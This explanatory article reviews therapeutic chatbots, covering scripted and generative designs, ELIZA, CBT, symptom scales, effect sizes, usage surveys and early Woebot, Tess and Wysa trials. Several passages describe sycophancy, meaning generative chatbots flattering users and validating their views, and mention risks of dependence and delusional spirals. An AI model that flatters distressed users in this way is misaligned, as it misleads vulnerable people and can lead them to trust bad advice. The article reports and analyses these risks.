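# Therapeutic chatbots: clinical evidence and regulation

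## What are therapeutic chatbots, and how is their effect measured?

Therapeutic chatbots are computer programs that hold conversations to relieve psychological distress or treat a mental disorder. A user types or speaks about a worry, a low mood or a bad night, and the program replies in ordinary language, often with an exercise to try. ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, is usually named as their ancestor. Smartphone apps such as Woebot introduced them to the public in the 2010s, and large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, have since made them much more widespread. In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in its *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a short briefing for Congress, that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care.

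### Kinds of chatbot

A scripted chatbot selects each reply from a set that people wrote in advance, using fixed rules or a classifier that sorts messages into categories. A generative chatbot uses a large language model to compose each reply word by word.

They also differ in purpose. Purpose-built chatbots are designed for mental health support. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots when distressed, lists three well-known ones: Woebot, which delivered a standard talking therapy to young adults in a trial; Wysa, which combines conversation with structured exercises; and Therabot, a generative chatbot that its developers tuned with experts' help. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude handle all kinds of tasks, and users talk to them about distress as well as homework and recipes. Companion chatbots maintain a personal relationship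 with the user, as a friend, partner or fictional character. The company behind one of them, Replika, reported more than 40 million users in 2025, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026).

Therapeutic chatbots are a loosely defined category. A purpose-built chatbot may be scripted (Woebot in its early trials) or generative (Therabot). *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) lists Replika alongside Woebot as a product marketed for mental health support, although most people would call Replika a companion. Anyone can also use a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT for therapy.

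### One message, two systems

Suppose a user writes, late at night: "I can't sleep and I feel useless."

A typical scripted chatbot first runs the user's message through a classifier, which scores it against a list of categories that its designers chose. A message might score 0.55 for sleep trouble, 0.35 for low self-worth and 0.04 for suicide risk (the numbers are invented). A rule then picks the script to follow. For example, it might send any message that scores above 0.10 for suicide risk to a crisis script, and every other message to the script for its highest-scoring category. This message would go to the sleep script, where the program shows a prewritten sympathetic sentence, asks how long the problem has lasted, offers a few buttons for the answer and moves on to a sleep exercise.

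The designers control every sentence in this exchange and the order of the sentences, so a clinician can read the whole script before any user does. But the designers can't be sure in advance that the branch will fit the person. In this case, the script ignores the second half of the message. A more careful script would ask which of the two problems to take first, but the designers would have to anticipate this combination and other unusual ones. If a classifier misses a veiled mention of suicide, the user is sent to the breathing exercises.

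A generative chatbot composes each reply instead of selecting it from a list. The software combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and the new message into one text. The model splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "That sounds", the token "really" might have a probability of 0.5 and "exhausting" 0.2. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The choice is usually partly random, so the same message may get different replies.

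This method can respond to both parts of the message and connect them, for instance by asking whether the user feels more useless after a bad night. It can also produce a list of sleep tips, or agree that the user has had a useless week. The developer influences which replies are likely through the training data, the system prompt and any filters that check incoming or outgoing messages, but nobody reads the reply before the user does. GAO notes that developers of purpose-built chatbots say they train them on mental health data and therapeutic techniques, but both purpose-built and general-purpose chatbots can give replies that sound confident and are wrong.

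Open-ended replies are also harder to test. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of how to evaluate emotional support from language models, points out that safety research has often checked whether a model refuses explicitly harmful requests. A message like "I can't sleep and I feel useless" gives the model no reason to refuse, but its reply could still do harm in an exchange that looks ordinary and kind.

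### Cognitive behavioral therapy and sycophancy

Most therapeutic chatbots draw on cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a structured treatment based largely on the work of the American psychiatrist Aaron Beck in the 1960s. Its premise is that thoughts, feelings and behavior affect one another, so changing one can change the others. A CBT therapist would ask the sleepless user what happened just before the thought "I'm useless", what evidence supports or contradicts it, and what a fairer thought might be. People who feel useless also tend to withdraw, which leaves them fewer chances to feel competent, so the therapist and user might plan one small, manageable activity for the next day. A separate CBT program for insomnia includes keeping regular hours and getting out of bed when unable to sleep. Courses are short, usually five to twenty sessions, with homework in between. Programmers took to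 CBT largely because much of it already existed as worksheets.

CBT depends on questioning what the client believes, but generative chatbots have a known tendency, called sycophancy, to agree with users and flatter them. It arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings of replies, and people often rate agreement highly. GAO describes ways to reduce sycophancy but no universal fix. Users can change settings or ask for bluntness, and companies can adjust system prompts and the reward signals used in training. At a discussion summarized in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, the psychologist Vaile Wright said a therapist's job is to find harmful patterns of thought and alternatives to them, whereas chatbots validate whatever the user is already doing, "which feels very good" but "is not therapy". Her description fits a general-purpose model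 with default settings better than a chatbot that runs scripted CBT exercises, which are designed to challenge the user.

Sycophancy also makes user satisfaction a poor measure of benefit. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), McBain, Cantor and colleagues found that 91.7% of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice rated it somewhat or very helpful. They warn that these ratings may reflect flattery as much as quality. Researchers need a measure of symptoms and a comparison group to learn whether a chatbot helps.

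### How a trial measures benefit

The usual measures are two short questionnaires that people fill in themselves. The PHQ-9, for depression, has nine questions about symptoms such as poor sleep, tiredness and thoughts of being better off dead. For each symptom, the person marks how often it has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 measures anxiety in the same way, with seven questions and a maximum score of 21.

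| Severity | PHQ-9 (depression) | GAD-7 (anxiety) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0–4 | 0–4 |
| Mild | 5–9 | 5–9 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 10–14 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | no such band |
| Severe | 20–27 | 15–21 |

Someone whose only symptoms are sleeping badly and feeling like a failure, both nearly every day, would score 6 on the PHQ-9, which is mild. A score on either scale is not a diagnosis, but clinicians often look more closely at 10 or above, and consider a 5-point fall on the PHQ-9 a meaningful improvement.

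A drop in symptom scores among a chatbot's users is by itself weak evidence that the chatbot helped, because people tend to seek help when they feel worst and many would have improved anyway. To account for this, a randomized controlled trial randomly assigns people to the chatbot or a comparison group. With enough participants, the groups should be similar in other respects, including ones nobody measured, so a later difference between them is good evidence that the chatbot had an effect.

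The meaning of a trial's result depends on what the comparison group receives. A waitlist control group gets nothing during the trial and the chatbot afterwards. This design tests whether the chatbot is better than waiting, but it can't separate the effect of the therapy from the effects of attention, hope and having something to do. An active control group gets something else that participants find credible, such as a workbook, another app or sessions with a human therapist. This design compares the chatbot with a real alternative, and the difference between groups is usually smaller.

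Trials use different questionnaires, so researchers convert their results to a common scale, the effect size. The most common version, Cohen's d, is:

d = (average of comparison group − average of chatbot group) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average, and "pooled" means that it combines the spread of both groups. For groups of equal size, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two squared standard deviations. With the subtraction in this order, a positive d favors the chatbot, since lower scores mean fewer symptoms. Some papers subtract in the opposite order and report the same benefit as a negative number.

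In a hypothetical trial, 100 people with an average PHQ-9 score of 14 are randomly assigned, 50 to a chatbot and 50 to a waitlist. Four weeks later, the chatbot group averages 9.0, with a standard deviation of 4.8, and the waitlist group averages 11.5, with a standard deviation of 5.2. The pooled standard deviation is √((4.8² + 5.2²) ÷ 2), or about 5.0, so d = (11.5 − 9.0) ÷ 5.0 = 0.5.

The statistician Jacob Cohen proposed a rough convention in which 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that about 69% of the chatbot group end up with fewer symptoms than the average person on the waitlist. The chatbot's maker could truthfully advertise a five-point improvement, from 14 to 9, even though the waitlist group improved by two and a half points without treatment. With only 50 people in each group, the estimate is also imprecise.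 Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.1 to 0.9.

If a third group of 50 people works through a CBT workbook and finishes at 10.0, with a standard deviation of 5.0, the chatbot's effect size against that group is only 0.2, and the confidence interval includes zero, even though the chatbot's users and their scores are the same. The effect size also depends on how much scores vary within the sample. If the researchers had admitted only people with very similar scores, and the pooled standard deviation had been 2.5, the original gap of 2.5 points would have given a d of 1.0. An effect size therefore means very little unless the comparison group and the sample are reported with it.

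### How many people use chatbots for mental health

The most prominent recent figure comes from GAO, which states that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported using a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. It is based on a survey by McBain and colleagues, who in November 2025 invited 1,727 young people from a panel that the research institute RAND recruits from random household addresses. Of the 1,009 who answered, 19.2% said they had ever asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which scales up to about 8.2 million people. Because the question covered any past use, some of that use may have been before 2025, and a single use counts the same as nightly use. Among those who said yes, 42.8% asked for advice at least monthly, 5.8% did so daily or almost daily, and nearly two-thirds had told no one.

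*Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, found 13.1%. The 2026 paper dates that survey to 2024, but the original gives February and March 2025, so the rise took eight or nine months. In the earlier survey, 65.5% of users sought advice at least monthly, or 8.6% of all respondents, compared with 8.2% of all respondents in the later one. If the two surveys are comparable (the wording and the panels differed somewhat), the growth came from people who sought advice less than once a month.

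Two good US polls from early 2026 found lower figures for adults. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, found that 16% of adults, or more than 40 million people, had used AI for information or advice about their mental health in the past year. Among those aged 18 to 29, the figure was 28%. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a much higher figure for personal and emotional support, 31%, but only among people who use a language model at least weekly.

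| Survey | When | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues | Feb–Mar 2025 | 1,058 Americans aged 12–21 | Ever sought advice or help when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
| Ueda and colleagues | Oct 2025 | 1,805 Americans aged 18–49, commercial online panel | Mental health support at least one day in a typical week | 35% |
| McBain and colleagues | Nov 2025 | 1,009 Americans aged 12–21 | Ever asked for mental health advice | 19.2% |
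| Enock and Margetts | Dec 2025 | Weekly users among 2,002 UK adults, online panel | Personal and emotional support | 31% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Feb 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Emotional support | 10% |
| KFF | Feb–Mar 2026 | 1,343 US adults | Mental health information or advice in the past year | 16% |

Much of the spread probably comes from who answered. Online panels attract people who are at ease with technology. In the British sample, 93% had used a language model, compared with 58% in an Ipsos poll that Enock and Margetts cite. Ueda and colleagues say their 35% should not be read as a national estimate. Question wording matters too. The JED Foundation, a mental health organization, carried out the newest large survey of minors, among 5,500 schoolchildren aged 9 to 17. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported that nearly two-thirds of them use chatbots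 both for schoolwork and as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. "Stressed" would include a child who asks ChatGPT whether a chemistry test will ruin their grades. The KFF, Pew and RAND figures deserve the most weight for national totals because those organizations drew their samples largely at random.

The 16% includes a good deal of use that isn't therapy. In KFF's poll, 11% of adults looked up symptoms or general information about a mental health condition, 11% asked for advice or coping skills, and 9% talked through personal concerns as they might with a companion. Of those who used AI for their mental health, 42% followed up with a mental health professional.

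## Why do people feel understood by simple programs?

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed the chatbot ELIZA between 1964 and 1966, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. Users typed on a typewriter connected to a shared mainframe, and the typewriter printed the program's replies. Weizenbaum published his method in *ELIZA* (1966), partly to make the program seem less magical. He wrote that once someone explains a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away". People confided in ELIZA anyway. The tendency to believe that a program understands because its replies read as if it does is now called the ELIZA effect.

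### How ELIZA produced a reply

ELIZA was a general text processor that took its keywords and rules from a separate file called a script. The largest script Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50 keywords. The best-known script imitated a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, an American psychologist whose method relies on reflecting clients' words back to them.

Suppose a user types "My mother says I worry about everything." Under the rules that Weizenbaum printed with the paper, the program does the following:

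1. It reads the sentence from left to right and looks up each word. "My" has a rank of 2 and "I" has a rank of 0, so the rules for "my" come first. The word "computer", with a rank of 50, would have beaten both.
2. During the same pass it swaps the pronouns. "My" becomes "your" and "I" becomes "you", which gives "your mother says you worry about everything".
3. It tries the patterns listed under the keyword until one fits. The first pattern for "my" is: any words, "your", any words, a family word, any words. The script tags "mother" as a family word, so the sentence splits into five parts. The first and third are empty, the fourth is "mother" and the fifth is "says you worry about everything".
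4. It fills in a reply template. This pattern has four, which the program uses in rotation. The first is a fixed sentence, "Tell me more about your family". The second is "Who else in your family" plus the fifth part, so if the first has already had its turn, the reply is "Who else in your family says you worry about everything".

If a message contains no keyword, the program can print a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or reuse something the user said earlier. Whenever "my" is the top keyword, the program stores a reworded copy of the sentence. Several messages later, the user might type "It's exhausting", which contains no keyword, and the program might print "But your mother says you worry about everything". To the user, the program seems like a therapist who has thought about the earlier remark and connected it to the new one.

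The rules respond only to the form of the words, and they fail easily. "I can't sleep and I feel useless" would get the reply "How do you know you can't sleep and you feel useless". With a comma after "sleep", the program would drop the rest of the sentence and reply "How do you know you can't sleep".

### Weizenbaum's objection and Colby's proposal

Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can plausibly act as if they know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a purpose in asking. ELIZA's users likewise credited the program with knowledge and insight that they had supplied themselves. This preserved their "sense of being heard and understood", which Weizenbaum thought could be an illusion between people as well.

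Weizenbaum's 1966 paper on ELIZA has no data on users. It says only that some were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, and warns that people who credit a computer with understanding may go on to credit it with judgment. The best-known evidence is an anecdote about his secretary. She was outraged at the invasion of her privacy when he told her he could read the logs of all the conversations, according to an account by the programmer Richard Wallace quoted on Seton Hill University's page about ELIZA. Weizenbaum himself wrote that she had watched him work on the program for months and still asked him to leave the room while she used it. The story is about only one person, but it suggests that people can feel listened to by a program without mistaking it for a human.

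In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), a book about what computers should not do, Weizenbaum argued that therapy requires one person to recognize another's experience, that a machine has no human life to draw on, and that some jobs should stay with people even if a machine could do them. He was also alarmed that psychiatrists had taken an interest in computer therapy. He believed that anyone who thought a program like ELIZA could treat patients must already see a therapist as a rule-following information processor.

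Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, did see therapists roughly that way. In 1966 he and two colleagues described a similar program and proposed it as a treatment. They argued that mental hospitals were short of therapists and that one time-shared computer could handle several hundred patients an hour. They expected human therapists to keep their jobs and become more efficient, and they said the program needed more work before clinical use.

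Colby's proposal depends on whether patients get better, which a trial can test. A successful trial would not refute most of Weizenbaum's objection, since he could accept that patients improved and still think it wrong to hand them to a machine. But his warning about misplaced judgment is a prediction about how people behave, which researchers can check.

### ELIZA in recent Turing tests

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a machine and tries to tell whether it is human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then pick the person. Over 1,023 games, judges picked ELIZA as the human 23% of the time and GPT-4o, a far more capable system, 21% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%. Judges picked GPT-4.5, a newer model, 73% of the time when it was instructed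 to play a humanlike character and 36% of the time when it wasn't, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), an earlier experiment by the same pair, judges held one conversation at a time. ELIZA convinced them it was human in 22% of games and GPT-3.5 in 20%, while real people did so in only 66%. Some judges thought ELIZA was too bad to be a modern AI system and took it for an uncooperative human.

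These results are weaker evidence for the ELIZA effect than they appear. About three in four judges picked the real person over ELIZA, and being mistaken for a rude stranger has little to do with making anyone feel understood. The effect of the character instruction is more informative, because the same model became far more convincing when its manner changed.

### Replies with the source hidden or labeled

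*When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could tell ChatGPT's replies from those of experts. The researchers wrote 18 short scenes from couple therapy and collected replies from ChatGPT and from 13 experts, mostly psychologists, who knew they were competing with it. For each scene, the researchers took the top-voted reply from each side and showed 830 US adults one of the two at random, without naming the source. Readers recognized the experts' replies 56.1% of the time and ChatGPT's 51.2% of the time, little better than chance.

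Readers also rated each reply on five criteria, such as whether it was caring and whether a good therapist would say it, for a total between 5 and 35. ChatGPT averaged 27.7 and the experts 26.1. Hatch and colleagues report this as a very large effect (d = 1.63), but individual ratings in their model vary by about 3 points, so the usual formula would put the effect nearer 0.5. ChatGPT's replies were also almost twice as long as the experts'.

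The reader's guess about the author made a bigger difference:

| Who wrote the reply | Average rating if the reader guessed a therapist | Average rating if the reader guessed ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30.0 | 25.5 |
| Therapist | 28.8 | 22.7 |

Hatch and colleagues call this an attribution bias, and it may be one. But readers guessed for themselves whether a person or a machine wrote a reply, and some may have guessed a machine because they found the reply cold.

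Researchers can keep readers' opinions of a reply from influencing its label by assigning labels at random. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* did this with about 1,050 readers. They rated advice labeled as human more empathic than advice labeled as AI, but the effect was small (d = 0.27). Advice labeled as the joint work of a human and AI did no better than advice labeled as AI alone. Medical advice isn't couple therapy, but the small effect suggests that much of the gap in the table came from readers who disliked a reply and therefore assumed a machine wrote it.

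In another experiment, people described a difficult situation of their own and received a reply from a person or from AI, with a true or false label of its source. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, summarize that the AI's replies made people feel more heard, but the AI label reduced this benefit. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that AI and human replies did equally well when the labels were accurate.

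Wenger and colleagues then let people choose between human and AI replies, which were labelled honestly in every study. In the first, 152 adults imagined 20 painful events, such as arriving at a parent's house to find that their father had died, and chose each time whether to hear from a human or an AI. They chose the human 57% of the time but rated the AI's replies almost a point higher on a seven-point scale and thought more effort had gone into them. The human replies in that study were a weak comparison, because they came from five undergraduate research assistants who each had to write 40. In a third study, the human replies included some by crisis responders and others that raters had picked for quality, and participants chose the human 62% of the time. In the fourth, people asked for replies to events from their own lives, and again they preferred to hear from a human but rated the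 AI higher.

Professionals are more critical of chatbots. In a survey described in the American Psychiatric Association's *New Research Human vs ChatGPT Therapists*, 75 mental health professionals and trainees read one CBT transcript from a human therapist and one from ChatGPT. About 29% rated the human highly effective, and fewer than 10% rated ChatGPT that way. They scored technique, such as setting an agenda and guiding the client toward discoveries, whereas most of the other experiments measured warmth.

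### A chatbot's sessions on a scale for therapists

Arthur Herbener and colleagues at Aarhus University in Denmark found a gap between a chatbot's warmth and its technique in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, a study of complete sessions. They gave 65 students with mild to moderate distress, such as worry or presentation anxiety, one 30-minute CBT session each with a generative chatbot. A second model tracked the time and moved the conversation from building rapport to describing the problem, trying an intervention and closing. Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which researchers normally use to grade human therapists. The maximum score is 66, and 40 counts as competent.

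*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026), on the news site PsyPost, reports that the chatbot scored at least 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in earlier studies. It scored higher than the humans on general skills such as empathy, validation and collaboration. Its weak points were finding the client's key beliefs, helping the client reach insights and adapting its techniques to the person.

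The comparison with human therapists is less reliable than the averages suggest. The chatbot scored somewhat worse than therapists across 17 earlier studies (d = −0.30), but there was no clear difference in the six with the best methods (d = −0.08), and the chatbot scored better in the five of medium quality (d = 0.52). Its overall deficit must therefore come from the remaining six studies, presumably the weakest. The raters also knew they were grading a chatbot, and they used a scale designed for recordings, where tone of voice is audible. These problems matter less for the contrast between the chatbot's own strengths and weaknesses, which fits what users of another generative chatbot reported. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues paid 125 people to try their company's prototype for two weeks. Participants found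 it emotionally validating but complained of limited personalization and depth.

Better software may fix some of this. Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a study of a system from the company Limbic that adds a clinical layer to a language model. Clinicians who didn't know the source of each session scored the system's CBT sessions 43% higher than sessions with the same model alone. Most of the system's sessions also scored higher than those of the human therapists, but the study included only six therapists, and they had to work by text.

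### Does feeling understood help?

The best argument that feeling understood helps patients comes from research on the therapeutic alliance, the bond between client and therapist together with their agreement on goals and tasks. The psychologist Christoph Flückiger and colleagues pooled 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients. According to Quartz (2026), the strength of the alliance was one of the most consistent predictors of success, whatever the type of therapy. The correlation was about 0.28, so alliance accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in outcomes. Some of that correlation may arise because patients who are getting better tend to think well of their therapist.

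People report such a bond with scripted chatbots too. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy et al., 2021) analyzed alliance questionnaires from 36,070 Woebot users. Alison Darcy founded the company that makes Woebot. The chatbot presented itself as a robot, so users were not deceived. Within five days of starting, they rated the bond 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with published averages of about 4.0 for individual CBT and 3.8 for group CBT. But people who disliked the app had little reason to stay and fill in a questionnaire, and the CBT averages came from other studies with different patients. The survey also can't show that the bond helped anyone get better.

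A bond with a program may not help a client in the same way as a bond with a person. The questionnaire's statements about the bond include being liked and appreciated by the therapist. A client who agrees with these statements about a human therapist could be right, and being liked by someone who could have disliked them may be part of what helps. Herbener and Damholdt (2025) point out in *A Theoretical Framework of the Processes of Change in Psychotherapy* that little is known about how therapy from an artificial agent produces change.

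A program could also help in a simpler way, by getting people to put their distress into words. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites an experiment in which people who disclosed their feelings in a 25-minute conversation benefited emotionally and psychologically, whether they believed their partner was a person or a program. If some of the benefit comes from the disclosure itself, the listener may only need to keep the speaker talking, which ELIZA could do in 1966.

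One objection is that feeling understood can make people comfortable enough not to change. *The Digital Mirror* (Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good therapist sometimes offers a different reading of events instead of mirroring the client, so that the client can see their own view as one among several. The paper calls these departures "calibrated mismatches" and expects generative chatbots to supply them seldom, because they tend to comply. It also raises a concern about dependence. Human therapy is supposed to make the client need the therapist less over time, whereas a chatbot is available at any hour, indefinitely.

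Cavalera and colleagues' argument about mirroring has some support in the Aarhus scores, where the chatbot did well at validating people but poorly at guiding them to new insights. Their argument about dependence has less support. They suggest that chatbots may trigger the brain's reward system and lead to compulsive use, but the brain imaging they cite concerns online feedback, which they liken to problematic social media use and gaming. Recorded cases of dependence and delusion are more direct evidence, though they can't show how common the problem is.

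Weizenbaum's warning about judgment applies even to users who never become dependent. Someone who gets a perceptive reply about their sleep may trust the next reply, about stopping their medication, only because the first was perceptive. That inference is reasonable with a human therapist, because a licensed person who listens carefully has probably learned something about medication too. A language model can give an excellent reply about sleep and a wrong one about medication. Both sides may well be right, and the same warmth that gets a user to try a CBT exercise may also get them to believe bad advice.

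### Do reminders that "this is an AI" change anything?

Several US states require some chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Labeling experiments give some reason to expect that this will have a modest effect on whether users feel understood. An AI label makes the same words seem somewhat less empathic, but people who know the source can still feel heard. Woebot's users and Weizenbaum's secretary also knew they were dealing with a program. Most people who feel understood by a chatbot don't believe a human is typing, so a reminder has no false belief to correct.

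Disclosing AI use has a larger effect when people expected a human. Psychiatric News' *For Psychotherapy Patients, No AI Is Better Than Any AI* describes a 2026 study in which Sidney Shaw and Darin Bell asked prospective patients about a therapist who used AI to improve their communication. Respondents rated using AI far less favorably than not using it, even when the therapist disclosed it.

None of these experiments tested a reminder that interrupts a long conversation or recurs daily, and the effect of a single label on a single reply is weak evidence of what such a reminder would do. People may stop noticing a repeated reminder, or a lonely user may find it hurtful at a bad moment. The closest evidence concerns warnings about excessive use. Some chatbots already show these warnings, but according to Cavalera and colleagues, they don't reliably prevent excessive use. A proper test would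 randomly assign regular users to versions with and without the reminder and track their symptoms, hours of use and willingness to act on bad advice over several months.

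## What did trials of scripted chatbots find?

Most of the early clinical evidence on therapeutic chatbots comes from three scripted products: Woebot, Wysa and Tess. People generally liked using them. In the first studies, depression eased somewhat more in people who used a chatbot than in those who were given an e-book or used the app very little, but three later trials found little or no difference in depression.

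This evidence is now partly historical. *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health* (2026), a trial that used Woebot, reports that the chatbot is off the market. The company behind Tess has closed. Reviewers have since pooled the results of many chatbot trials, as in *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* (2026). Newer trials test generative chatbots.

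### How Woebot, Wysa and Tess worked

Woebot messaged its users every day or two. A conversation opened with a question about what was going on in the user's life and another about mood, which the user answered with a word or an emoji. The user then got a short CBT lesson, such as a video or a word game about distorted thinking. Each conversation took between 90 seconds and 10 minutes (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017, *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*). Users also got a weekly chart of their moods with a brief description of the pattern.

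The conversations followed a decision tree, a branching set of prewritten messages in which each answer determines the next message. Users could tap a suggested reply or type their own, and at certain points software interpreted the typed text to choose a branch. If someone reported feeling anxious, for example, the chatbot offered help with whatever was making them anxious. The tree was the same for everyone and did not change as people used it. Woebot's introduction compared the program to a "choose your own adventure self-help book".

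Tess, made by X2AI, ran on existing messaging services such as Facebook Messenger and relied more on free text. Mental health professionals wrote its replies and matched them to emotions and topics. After each exercise, Tess asked whether it had helped, and the software coded the answer as positive, negative or neutral. A user who liked a CBT exercise but disliked one on self-compassion would then get more CBT. Wysa also combines typed messages with scripted reply options, as *Effectiveness of a Mental Health Chatbot for People With Chronic Diseases* describes. It delivers most of its self-care exercises through the chat.

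All three depended on software that could tell what a user meant. *An Empathy-Driven, Conversational Artificial Intelligence Agent (Wysa) for Digital Mental Well-Being* (Inkster, Sarda and Subramanian, 2018) tested a Wysa classifier that looked for objections, such as "That's not what I said". It classified 99.2% of messages correctly, but only 1.6% of messages were objections, so a classifier that never detected one would have been right about 98% of the time. Wysa's classifier missed 38% of the objections, and a quarter of the messages it flagged weren't objections. It also skipped almost a fifth of all messages because they contained emoticons, special characters or several lines of text.

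### The 2017 Woebot trial

Fitzpatrick and colleagues recruited 70 students aged 18 to 28 through a university community's social media. The students reported symptoms of depression or anxiety but didn't need a diagnosis to take part. An algorithm randomly assigned 34 to use Woebot for two weeks and 36 to receive a link to a free e-book about depression in college students, published by the US National Institute of Mental Health. The students knew which group they were in, and each could earn $20 for completing the questionnaires.

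| Average score | E-book, start | E-book, end | Woebot, start | Woebot, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 13.3 | 13.7 | 14.3 | 11.1 |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 19.0 | 16.8 | 18.1 | 17.4 |

The final scores are estimates adjusted for starting scores. The Woebot group's average final depression score was 2.5 points lower than the e-book group's, a statistically significant difference with a moderate effect size (d = 0.44). The Woebot group improved by about 3 points, less than the 5 that clinicians consider meaningful, and its average score stayed in the moderate range.

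Students who completed the study became less anxious whether they had Woebot or the e-book, with no significant difference between the groups. The anxiety scores are strangely high. They average 18 or 19 out of 21, which is severe, yet these students had only moderate depression on average and the researchers describe them as a nonclinical population.

The depression result also has some odd features. Within the Woebot group, by far the largest change was on the question about moving slowly or being restless (d = 2.09), while scores for feeling down (0.14), sleep (0.12) and energy (0.06) hardly changed.

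Dropout is a bigger problem, because Fitzpatrick and colleagues lost 31% of the e-book group but only 9% of the Woebot group. They estimated the missing scores statistically, which works well only if the data they collected can predict how the dropouts were doing. If students in the e-book group dropped out because they felt better, the e-book would look less helpful than it was.

The e-book was also a weak comparison. It contained no CBT exercises and sent no daily messages, and the researchers couldn't tell how many students read it. Woebot's advantage could therefore have come from the conversation, the CBT or the daily messages. The paper recommends comparing Woebot with an interactive online CBT course.

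The trial offers stronger evidence that students would use the program. Woebot users checked in an average of 12 times in two weeks and rated their satisfaction 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the e-book. Their most common complaint was that Woebot got confused by unexpected answers. Darcy's company made Woebot and collected the usage data, while Stanford University collected the rest.

### The Tess student trial

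*Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* (Fulmer, Joerin and colleagues, 2018) reports a very similar trial with 75 students from 15 US universities. One group had Tess for two weeks with daily messages, another for four weeks with less frequent messages, and a third got the same e-book as in the Woebot trial. Only one student dropped out, unusually few for an online study that paid $20. X2AI handled the data collection and analysis, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper.

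The paper reports that depression fell significantly in the two-week Tess group compared with the e-book group, with an effect size of 0.68. Anxiety fell in both Tess groups, while depression and anxiety symptoms rose slightly in the e-book group.

However, the two-week Tess group completed its final questionnaires after two weeks and the e-book group after four. The four-week Tess group, which also completed them after four weeks, had no significant advantage over the e-book group on depression. The groups also differed in anxiety at the start, when the e-book group averaged 9.5 on the anxiety scale and the Tess groups averaged 6.7 and 7.5. Average depression was only mild in all three groups, so the trial provides little evidence about people with more serious symptoms.

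In August 2026, the journal published a correction. The original paper had quoted two sympathetic replies from Tess, including "I guess we all feel a little lonely sometimes". Both were identical to replies that Fitzpatrick and colleagues had quoted from Woebot. In *Correction*, Fulmer, Joerin and colleagues (2026) call the passage an oversight and delete it. They couldn't verify a replacement because X2AI has gone out of business and the chat transcripts no longer exist, so nobody can now check what Tess told the students. The correction leaves the symptom results unchanged.

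### Wysa: app users and NHS patients

The first well-known Wysa study was not a randomized trial. Inkster and colleagues, who included Wysa staff, looked at 129 anonymous users who had the highest possible score on a two-question depression screen and had completed the PHQ-9 in the app twice, at least two weeks apart. They compared 108 "high users", who had opened the app between the two questionnaires, with 21 "low users", who hadn't.

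High users improved by 5.8 points on the PHQ-9 and low users by 3.5. Inkster and colleagues put the effect at roughly d = 0.47, using a conversion from ranked scores. The usual formula gives about 0.35. When the researchers included people with somewhat lower screening scores, the difference between high and low users was no longer statistically significant.

Some of the improvement in both groups was probably regression to the mean, the tendency of people selected for extreme scores to score closer to average the next time. Comparing two groups of users helps correct for this, but people chose how much to use Wysa. Those who were already recovering may have had more energy to use it, and those who found it useless may have stopped. The study also excluded everyone who never completed a second questionnaire.

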